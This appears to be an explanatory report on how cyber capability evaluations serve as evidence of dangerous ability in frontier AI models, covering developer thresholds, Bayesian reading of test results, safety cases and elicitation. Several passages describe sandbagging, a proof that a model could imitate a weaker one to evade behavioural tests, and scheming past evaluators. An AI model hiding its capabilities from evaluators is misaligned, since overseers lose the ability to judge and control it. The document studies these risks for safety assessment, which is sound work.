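# Cybersecurity evaluations as evidence of dangerous capability in frontier AI models

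## What a cyber capability assessment has to decide

A cyber capability assessment evaluates whether an AI model has a dangerous ability to attack computer systems. Developers carry one out before they release a powerful new model, and some governments have institutes that run their own tests. The assessor has to decide whether the model could help someone disable critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or cause widespread economic damage.

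The skills that would make a model dangerous also make it useful. A model that can find a flaw in a program for a criminal can also find it for the program's maker, who can then repair it. An assessor therefore has to show more than that a model is good at security work. The assessment has to specify how good the model is, for which users and against which targets, and how that compares with what an attacker could already do with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools.

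The large developers have tried to settle these points in advance through frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will manage the most severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. The company names the risks, sets the levels of ability that call for action, describes how it will check whether a model has reached them, and commits to safeguards. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to publish a framework. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, counted six signatories without one as of January 2026, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one.

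### How an attack unfolds

An attack on a large organisation goes through a sequence of stages that security specialists call a kill chain. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, learning who works at the target, which of its computers can be reached from the internet and what software those computers run. To get in, they may trick an employee into opening an attachment or giving up a password (social engineering), or they may exploit a flaw, which means using a mistake in a program to make it do something its developers never intended. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Once inside one machine, the attackers raise their privileges from ordinary user to administrator and move to other machines, staying hidden as they go. Finally, they do what they came for, such as copying data, locking files for ransom or destroying systems.

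The NotPetya attack of June 2017 followed this pattern. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, broke into the company behind a Ukrainian accounting program and sent out their malware (malicious software) through the program's updates. On each infected computer, the malware stole passwords and used them, along with a flaw in Windows, to copy itself across the network. It then made the computers unusable. It spread far beyond Ukraine, paralysed the shipping company Maersk and, by a White House estimate, cost more than $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw three months earlier, so the malware could spread without a zero-day wherever companies had been slow to update.

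Whether harm on that scale counts as severe depends on the document. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company keeps to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Losses from a second NotPetya would be ten times the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold but at most a tenth of the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

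Developers use the kill chain in threat modelling to work out where a model could make a difference. They start from the worst outcomes and trace the steps that lead to them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It recommends looking for bottlenecks, which are steps where attackers tend to get stuck because they lack skill, time or money. Help with easy steps changes little, but a model that gets attackers past a bottleneck may put a whole class of attack within their reach.

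It also matters whether a person or an AI carries the work from one stage to the next. A chatbot can explain a step, but a person still has to take it. An AI agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it run a command, read the result and choose what to do next. Because no person directs each move, an agent may attempt the entire chain.

### Where developers draw the line

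A company sets a threshold in advance so that it does not have to decide what counts as dangerous just before a launch. Thresholds can be based on compute, risk, outcomes or capability. A compute threshold uses the amount of computing that went into training a model, which is easy to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold caps the probability or size of the harm itself, which is what everyone ultimately cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help bring about a particular harmful event, which requires someone to write a complete and realistic scenario. A capability threshold sets a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Capability tracks danger better than compute does, and testers can measure it more easily than risk.

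According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers have chosen capability thresholds for cyberattacks. The Forum also sees merit in a mixed approach that uses compute to pick out the models that need a closer look, then compares each with an older reference model.

The Forum finds that the frameworks are converging on two thresholds. The first concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model crosses this threshold when it gives people with limited security expertise substantial help with sophisticated attacks, which increases the number of people who can mount a serious attack. The second concerns autonomy, and a model crosses it when it can execute an attack from end to end without human intervention. Such a model removes the limits that human operators impose on any campaign, because it can work without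 rest and against many targets at once.

The texts behind this agreement are rather different from one another. In early 2026 the Forum and Jackson and colleagues recorded them roughly as follows, with the developers' own terms in quotation marks.

| Developer and level | Who attacks | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Unspecified | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
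| OpenAI, Critical | The model, equipped with tools | Build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
| Anthropic (2025 text) | Unspecified | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, for instance through chains of zero-days, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions |
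| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Unspecified | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, three outcomes | Mostly the model | Break into a company-sized network with best-practice protection; find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can repair them; cause widespread economic damage through long-running scams |
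| Microsoft, High | A person of low to medium skill | Give "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | A person of low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Give the unskilled person "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major flaws, or let the expert use novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Amazon | A person with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking | Give "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |

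The frameworks agree less than the Forum's summary suggests. "Non-expert uplift" fits Microsoft's text well but Amazon's only loosely, since Amazon means someone with real training. OpenAI names no human beneficiary. The Forum concedes that the frameworks barely address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which could do the most harm, though Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. Amazon's definition also requires new flaws, so it would exclude an agent that ran something like NotPetya against hundreds of badly maintained companies using a flaw with a known fix. OpenAI might count the same agent as High.

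OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to the public. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft has two lower levels, for models that only gather public information or help with simple phishing, so that it can track progress well before models become seriously dangerous.

### Which texts still hold

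OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together, but the thresholds have so far remained in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, repeats the two Critical conditions in almost the same words and rates Astra as the first model to meet them. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still refer to Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

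Anthropic's policy has changed more. Jackson and colleagues trace the sentence in the table to version 2.2, from May 2025. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from April 2, has a table of four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. The Forum's entry for Anthropic was therefore out of date within two months of publication. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions since 3.1 on its policy page, the latest in force from July 8. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons but no new one for cyberattacks, so the policy probably still lacks one.

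Anthropic still appears to sort models by cyber ability. Jackson and colleagues report that its Frontier Compliance Framework, one of the separate documents it uses to handle some legal obligations, contains risk tiers for cyber offence that take account of novelty, persistence and the degree of automation.

### Words without a measure

These texts depend mostly on the words "significant", "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient", and the developers don't quantify any of them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each company must use its own judgement about how much uplift is too much, which makes the results hard to compare across companies. Jackson and colleagues are more critical, arguing that such vague words could let the threshold gradually rise as models improve, so that no model ever reaches it.

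Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. Amazon uses publicly available research and tools. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools that existed in 2021, but its cyber thresholds include no such date. If a company instead compares each new model with the last one, each increase in uplift can look small even when the total is large. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers may come to accept intolerable risk this way.

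"Hardened" has the same weakness. In ordinary security use, a hardened target is a system whose owners have patched it, configured it well and protected it according to current good practice. But good practice changes, and the Forum finds limited consensus on what it includes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paraphrases the term as "well-protected", which is no easier to test. Meta at least gives examples: full patching, and logins that require a second proof of identity besides the password. Two assessors could run the same attack on two networks described as "hardened" and, in good faith, reach opposite verdicts.

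Some developers have tried numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. Meta's scenario for zero-days refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. The company later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Such thresholds give testers a specific target, but they measure an attacker's effort and don't show how much damage would follow.

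A deeper disagreement concerns zero-days, which nearly every developer treats as a marker of danger. OpenAI argues that attacks using unknown flaws are generally the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable. Jackson and colleagues reply that focusing on rare, spectacular abilities can hide steady gains in common techniques. NotPetya gives their objection some support, since it exploited a flaw that already had a patch in 2017. It does not refute OpenAI, because companies could have protected themselves from that flaw by installing the patch, while even careful companies would have had no patch for a true zero-day.

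### From a threshold to a set of tests

An evaluation is one structured test of what a model can do. A capability assessment gathers and weighs all the evidence, usually by combining several evaluations with expert analysis of the results. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single evaluation will show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and acknowledges that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence would. It provisionally advises comparing the model with the best alternative an attacker already has on five abilities: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, extending access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target unaided.

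Testers assess cyber capability with five kinds of test. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, from multiple-choice quizzes to exploiting flaws in real software, that testers can easily repeat on different models. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, an agent must solve a self-contained hacking exercise, usually by finding a hidden string of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute built one without deliberately planting a way in. In red teaming, human security experts probe the model without a fixed list of tasks. In a controlled trial, researchers give some people the model and others only search engines or existing tools, then compare the two groups' performance.

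## How a test result counts as evidence

The evidential value of a test result is how much it should change an assessor's belief that the model has the dangerous ability. Because the tasks in these tests are attacks or parts of attacks, a pass should raise that belief and a failure should lower it. A quiz that every recent model answers almost perfectly provides very little evidence, because a harmless model would do as well on it as a dangerous one.

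### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express the value of a piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result would be if the model had the ability with how probable it would be if the model lacked it:

likelihood ratio = P(result | model is capable) ÷ P(result | model is not capable)

A likelihood ratio above 1 should raise the assessor's belief, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In the form that *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) uses, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

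Suppose an assessor thinks, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model can break into company networks. The assessor then gives it a hacking exercise that a capable model would pass 90% of the time. An incapable model would pass 30% of the time, perhaps through luck or because its training included a similar exercise. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, so it raises the odds that the model is capable from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 1/7, so it lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%.

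Now suppose the testers used a scaffold so clumsy that even a capable model would pass only half the time. The ratio for a failure is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, and the belief drops only to about 15%. An assessor who did not know about the scaffold would still report 3%, which is too low.

| Test (belief beforehand: 20%) | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
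|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise, run well | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| The exercise with a clumsy scaffold | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| A much harder exercise | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

The last row shows why assessors want tests of different difficulty. Almost no incapable model could pass the harder exercise, so a pass is close to decisive evidence of capability, but many capable models would fail it too. If the testers run the easier exercise well, a failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a pass is that the model has it.

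A success rate therefore means little without a comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about attempts to draw harmful output from a model. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence either way. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed attempts provide less evidence than one failed attempt with the first method.

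Another problem is that failed trials are weak evidence against rare successes. Kaur calculates that 520 trials without a harmful output barely distinguish a model that produces one harmful output per 1,000 trials from a model that produces one per 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower a 20% belief in the higher rate to about 16%. Similarly, a model that succeeds in one of every hundred hacking attempts will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who can automate the attempts may need only one success.

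Assessors can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the tests are independent. Two independent failures on the well-run exercise would bring the belief down to about 0.5%. If a broken tool caused both, the second adds almost nothing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim were true. A dozen evaluations that share a scaffold and a style of task may provide little more evidence than two or three.

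Nobody has models known to be dangerous on which to measure these pass rates, so in practice the ratios are judgements. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty in court. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) warns that an expert's ratio depends on the expert's assumptions and may differ from the one a juror would reach. It recommends examining the range of ratios that other reasonable assumptions would give. A developer that tests its own model also relies on its own assumptions, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

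### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold describes something that happens in the world, such as an automated attack on a well-protected company, while a score describes what happened in a test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to start with the decision-maker's concern, then identify the ability that matters and the level at which it becomes dangerous, and only then decide on the test. Once the result is in, the assessor has to argue through the same steps in reverse, from the result to the concern, which takes five premises.

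The task has to represent a real step in an attack. Testers usually need such proxy tasks because thresholds are abstract and because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, cost or ethics may rule out testing the whole act. The main objection is that proxies leave out much of what makes the real step hard. A model attempting a CTF challenge knows there is a flag to find, while a real intruder may spend weeks on a system without knowing whether it has a usable flaw.

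The testers must also have tested the model at its full capability. They may have missed the prompts, tools or token budget it needed to perform its best, which is the problem of elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that a model may fail with today's tools and pass with tools released a few months later. A model might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

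The score also has to be accurate. Published solutions can leak into training data and inflate it, a grader can make mistakes, and chance affects every run. Many researchers do not check how much chance affects their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so the share for cybersecurity may be different, but readers should be cautious about trusting a gap of a few points between two models.

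Even an accurate score on a realistic task matters only if the task tests a step that is a real obstacle for attackers, and experts can choose the wrong step. For example, a model's inability to find zero-days does not hinder an attacker who can use a known flaw, as the NotPetya attackers did. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that testers usually examine one model at a time, whereas an attacker could combine two models, using each to get past the obstacle that stops the other.

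Finally, the setting has to resemble real targets. Critics usually object that cyber ranges have no defenders, so nobody notices the intruder, cuts off its access or changes the passwords. A model that takes over such a network might lose its access to a real one within an hour.

These objections affect passes and failures differently. Missing defenders and leaked solutions make a test easier, so they weaken a pass as evidence but strengthen a failure, because a model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one. Weak elicitation mainly weakens a failure. In the worked example, the clumsy scaffold made a failure much weaker evidence, while a pass still raised the belief from 20% to 29%. A wrongly chosen obstacle undermines both results. Calling a test unrealistic is therefore not enough to dismiss its result; the critic also needs to say whether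 the real task would have been easier or harder.

### Why safety takes more proving than danger

Showing that a model is safe is harder than showing that it is dangerous, because the assessor has to rule out every route to serious harm rather than find just one.

If a model breaks into a realistic, well-defended network, the assessor still has to show that the score is accurate, that the task and setting are close enough to a real attack, and that attackers could not already do as much without the model. But the assessor does not have to show that the model was tested at full strength, because better elicitation could only have improved its performance. How the model would have done on other tests does not matter either.

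If a model fails a test, the assessor can conclude that it is safe only if it was tested at full strength and several other premises hold. Attackers must have no way around the step that stopped the model. The testers must have thought of every serious kind of attack and chosen tasks that cover them. Tools and training methods that appear after release must not change the result. All of these premises concern things the testers did not observe, and a mistake in any of them can make a dangerous model look safe.

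For this reason, many researchers treat test results as lower bounds on ability. In the formal model of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), testers estimate a system's danger from the highest level that any of their tests reveals. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) goes further and proves a limit on what testers can learn from behaviour. A model that draws all the evaluator's distinctions between inputs, and some finer ones, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would, provided it knows how the evaluator perceives the inputs. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test will expose it, even with more elicitation. But a model that misses a distinction the evaluator draws must give the same answer to both inputs, and an evaluator who tries both will notice.

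Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model lacks an ability only if we assume that the model cooperated. The logic is right, but the proof shows only that perfect concealment is possible, not how likely a model is to know its evaluator well enough to do this, or to want to deceive it. More effort by the testers does help when a model fails because of a poor prompt or a missing tool.

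Developers can allow for the uncertainty by acting early. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative safety margins. DeepMind's paper describes a common version, in which the developer sets a warning to trigger some months of progress, or some amount of computing, before the model is likely to reach the threshold. Such a margin protects against modest errors, but its size is still a guess about how much more capability others will get from the model than the testers did.

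### Three ways to make the argument

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three types of capability assessment, which differ mainly in the premises they rely on. Developers often treat them as successive stages.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. The developer may argue that the new model scores lower than an older one that was safe without safeguards, or about the same as one that was safe with safeguards that the new model will also have. This avoids most of the difficult questions about obstacles and realistic settings, because the developer can rely on the older model's record instead. The tasks need only track dangerous ability roughly, but the comparison must be fair, with the same prompting, no leaked answers and equal effort at elicitation. The earlier verdict must also be sound, because any error about the older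 model carries over to the new one. The method has little to offer in the cases where a developer most needs an answer, which are when a model outperforms everything before it or gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old benchmarks do not measure.

In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has an ability that experts believe attackers lack, such as finding a zero-day. If the model lacks it too, the developer argues that the bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model. This argument depends mostly on the premises about real obstacles and full strength. One missing ability is enough to clear the model, but only if the attack cannot succeed without it. The Forum considers it especially hard to decide what level of performance would meaningfully lower the barrier. It also notes that a model that fails the chosen test may still help attackers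 in untested ways.

In a threat simulation assessment, the model or people using it carry out a large part of an attack from beginning to end. Testers do not have to know in advance which step is the obstacle, because they can see where the attempt fails, but the results depend heavily on the setting. The Forum calls simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available, but advises caution about negative results, since the model might have succeeded in a slightly different scenario or a larger trial. Simulations can also overestimate risk, because organisers give participants a clear goal and working equipment, which real attackers would have to provide for themselves.

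All three assume that the model was tested at full strength and that its score is accurate, although a relative assessment can assume equal effort on both models instead of full strength. A developer that moves from benchmarks to simulations makes fewer assumptions about what holds attackers back, but the model might still have been able to do better.

### Writing the argument down

Other industries already used safety cases to set out arguments like these. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could start with the arguments already implicit in their frameworks.

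*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers offensive cyber ability. The paper, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and what is now the AI Security Institute, uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The alternatives are a control argument, which relies on safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model's good behaviour.

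The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. It first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically trained person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer chooses two sets of CTF challenges as proxies, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them. The final claim is only that the model did not score above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next rank above the non-expert, in the evaluation.

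For each step, the developer must also write down the assumption that makes it valid, called a side-claim, and the known ways it could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some side-claims, including the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. They think uncertainty about whether such lists are complete may be the central challenge for AI safety cases.

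Two parts of the template look weak. First, Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be worrying elsewhere. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. Second, nobody can test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot recall a model whose files anyone can download.

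The template treats every claim as either true or false. Barrett and colleagues tried to assign probabilities instead, using a safety engineering method called Assurance 2.0. They applied it to one small part of the argument, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and withdraw the model within seven days. That claim rests on seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each component. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. The complete safety case has many more components. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could lower the confidence needed in each component, but this part of the argument has none.

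The same researchers estimated how likely each of the template's defeaters was to hold by asking 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, over several rounds and combining the answers.

| What the developer relies on | How it could fail | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for new kinds of attack | Harm comes faster than the monitoring can catch it | 71% |
| Willingness to withdraw the model | The developer has strong incentives not to | 67% |
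| A complete list of known attacks | Some serious methods remain secret | 69% |
| Well-chosen tasks | Evaluators under pressure choose tasks that suit the developer | 66% |
| Scores that reflect real ability | Combined scores miss what the model can do | 68% |
| Up-to-date elicitation | Others keep their improvements to themselves | 62% |
| Thorough fine-tuning by the testers | Attackers have better training data | 73% |
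| Fine-tuning that exposes sandbagging | The model schemes its way past it | 19% |

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The copies gave similar answers each time, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and the estimates assume that the developer has not yet done anything to fix the problems. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look. Safety engineers are also wary of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one a positive view. That one had used Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues have since proposed for estimating the harm from AI-enabled attacks.

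Google DeepMind applied the inability argument to a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for a different danger, that the model might secretly pursue its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. They declined to publish likelihood ratios because they would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

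The reviewers also disputed the premise about obstacles. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with no stealth involved. If one bad change from a trusted source can do that much damage, a model with the right access might not need exceptional stealth. The example does not prove that a malicious change would get through as easily as an accidental one, but it means DeepMind has to explain why it would not.

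A polished safety case may also be weaker evidence than it used to be that a company understands the risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that under time pressure, and with AI writing some of the documents, a company can produce a safety case without anyone there understanding the risks. It proposes that the person who approves a release should have to explain the argument, challenge it and list what they do not understand. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested it on a real decision-maker.

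Developers can no longer make the template's main claim, that a model is incapable of serious harm, about their strongest models. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it has to make a control argument instead, using capability tests to show how much the safeguards must withstand.

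## Elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), research suggests that good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. That range covers AI tasks in general, and the gain on hacking tasks may differ. But an assessor who neglects elicitation could be rating a much weaker system than the one attackers will use.

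### Ability, willingness and performance

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do under the best conditions, but testers observe only how it performs with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget. Performance also depends on whether the model attempts the task, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal scores zero, just as a failed attempt does.

Testers have to read the transcripts to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends looking for subtle refusals as well as open ones. Testers can search for phrases typical of refusals or have another model flag suspicious passages, provided that people check a sample of that model's judgments.

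Testers cause some of the remaining failures. METR (2024), a research non-profit, distinguishes "spurious" bottlenecks, which testers could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. For example, a bottleneck is spurious if the model chooses the right command but a faulty tool cuts off the output. The Frontier Model Forum adds a middle category of limits that some attackers could overcome in some situations. Assigning a failure to a category takes judgement, because a fix may seem obvious only to a tester who has looked hard for one.

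NAAIMES defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities at the level relevant to the question, which is not always the maximum. A company choosing a model for customer service wants to know how well it usually works, while an assessor looking for dangerous capabilities usually wants to know how well it could work for a determined attacker.

### Tools, scaffolds and prompts

Testers usually give a model a command line, a way to run programs and sometimes internet access, using a scaffold to connect the model to these tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent cannot work at all below some minimum level of scaffolding, that a few basic tools then raise its success rate steeply, and that more scaffolding after that adds little. As evidence, it cites an agent with a deliberately minimal scaffold that scored about 74% on a common software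 engineering benchmark.

On cyber tasks, the gains from a better scaffold can continue well beyond the basics. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, built an agent that revises its own scaffold after failed attempts. They compared it with the minimal scaffold it started from, allowing up to 16 attempts per task in both cases. The tasks were CTF challenges, penetration tests (authorised break-ins to test a system's security) and exploits of real software flaws. Across four models, the revised scaffolds solved on average 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks. Their results varied widely:

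| Tasks and model | Solved per attempt, fixed scaffold | Solved within 16 attempts, fixed scaffold | Solved within 16 attempts, self-revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges, Kimi-K2.5 | 30.4% | 39.6% | 54.7% |
| Penetration tests, Qwen3-235B | 13.4% | 24.3% | 63.6% |
| Real flaws, not described to the agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Real flaws, described to the agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

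The comparison somewhat favours the self-revising agent, because it counts attempts but not the extra computing used to diagnose failures and rewrite the scaffold. The study also left out the strongest closed models, which may need less help. Still, a tester using only the fixed scaffold on the penetration tests would have measured less than half the success rate Qwen3-235B could reach.

More elaborate scaffolds do not always produce better results. On the same penetration tests, Kimi-K2.5 solved 60% within four attempts using the minimal scaffold, but only 42% and 39% using two specialised scaffolds designed by people. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) concludes that the best scaffold for cyber work combines several others. If so, testers who use a single scaffold, even a good one, will underestimate what an attacker could do with several.

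Testers can easily change the prompt by clarifying the instructions, using a format that suits the model or asking it to break the task into parts. The main danger is overfitting. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same challenges and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploring by hand, typically 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% for the final score.

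Cyber test suites are often too small for this to work well. AISI's suite of 71 CTF challenges would have only 14 to 21 left for the final score, too few for a precise estimate. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Overfitting inflates scores, which makes a pass less convincing.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits how many tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. A small budget can stop an agent while it is still making progress. Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so to use a very large budget, the scaffold has to replace older parts of the record with summaries.

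AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released from August 2024 to February 2026, on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control network. The researchers counted how many steps of the attack each model completed. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to obtain these gains.

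A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports the same pattern on shorter hacking tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

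Much of the gain from larger token budgets comes from harder tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with an hour of human work corresponding to millions of tokens. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, which are often the ones most like a real attack.

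*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, qualifies the finding that there is no plateau. On the 71 CTF challenges, all ten models analysed were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. But the study set a low bar, counting a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On the simulated company network, two of five models, both from Anthropic, had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much stronger Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

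Extra tokens help less on some other kinds of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget and gained only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. The set-up of the CTF tests probably contributed too, because the model learned whether its answer was right and could keep trying if it wasn't. Real attackers often, but not always, get similar feedback, such as when a stolen password works.

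### Why AISI caps its trend series

AISI uses a much smaller token budget when it tracks progress over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it could compare old and new models under equal conditions. Without the cap, the newest models also succeed too often for the tasks to measure their capability.

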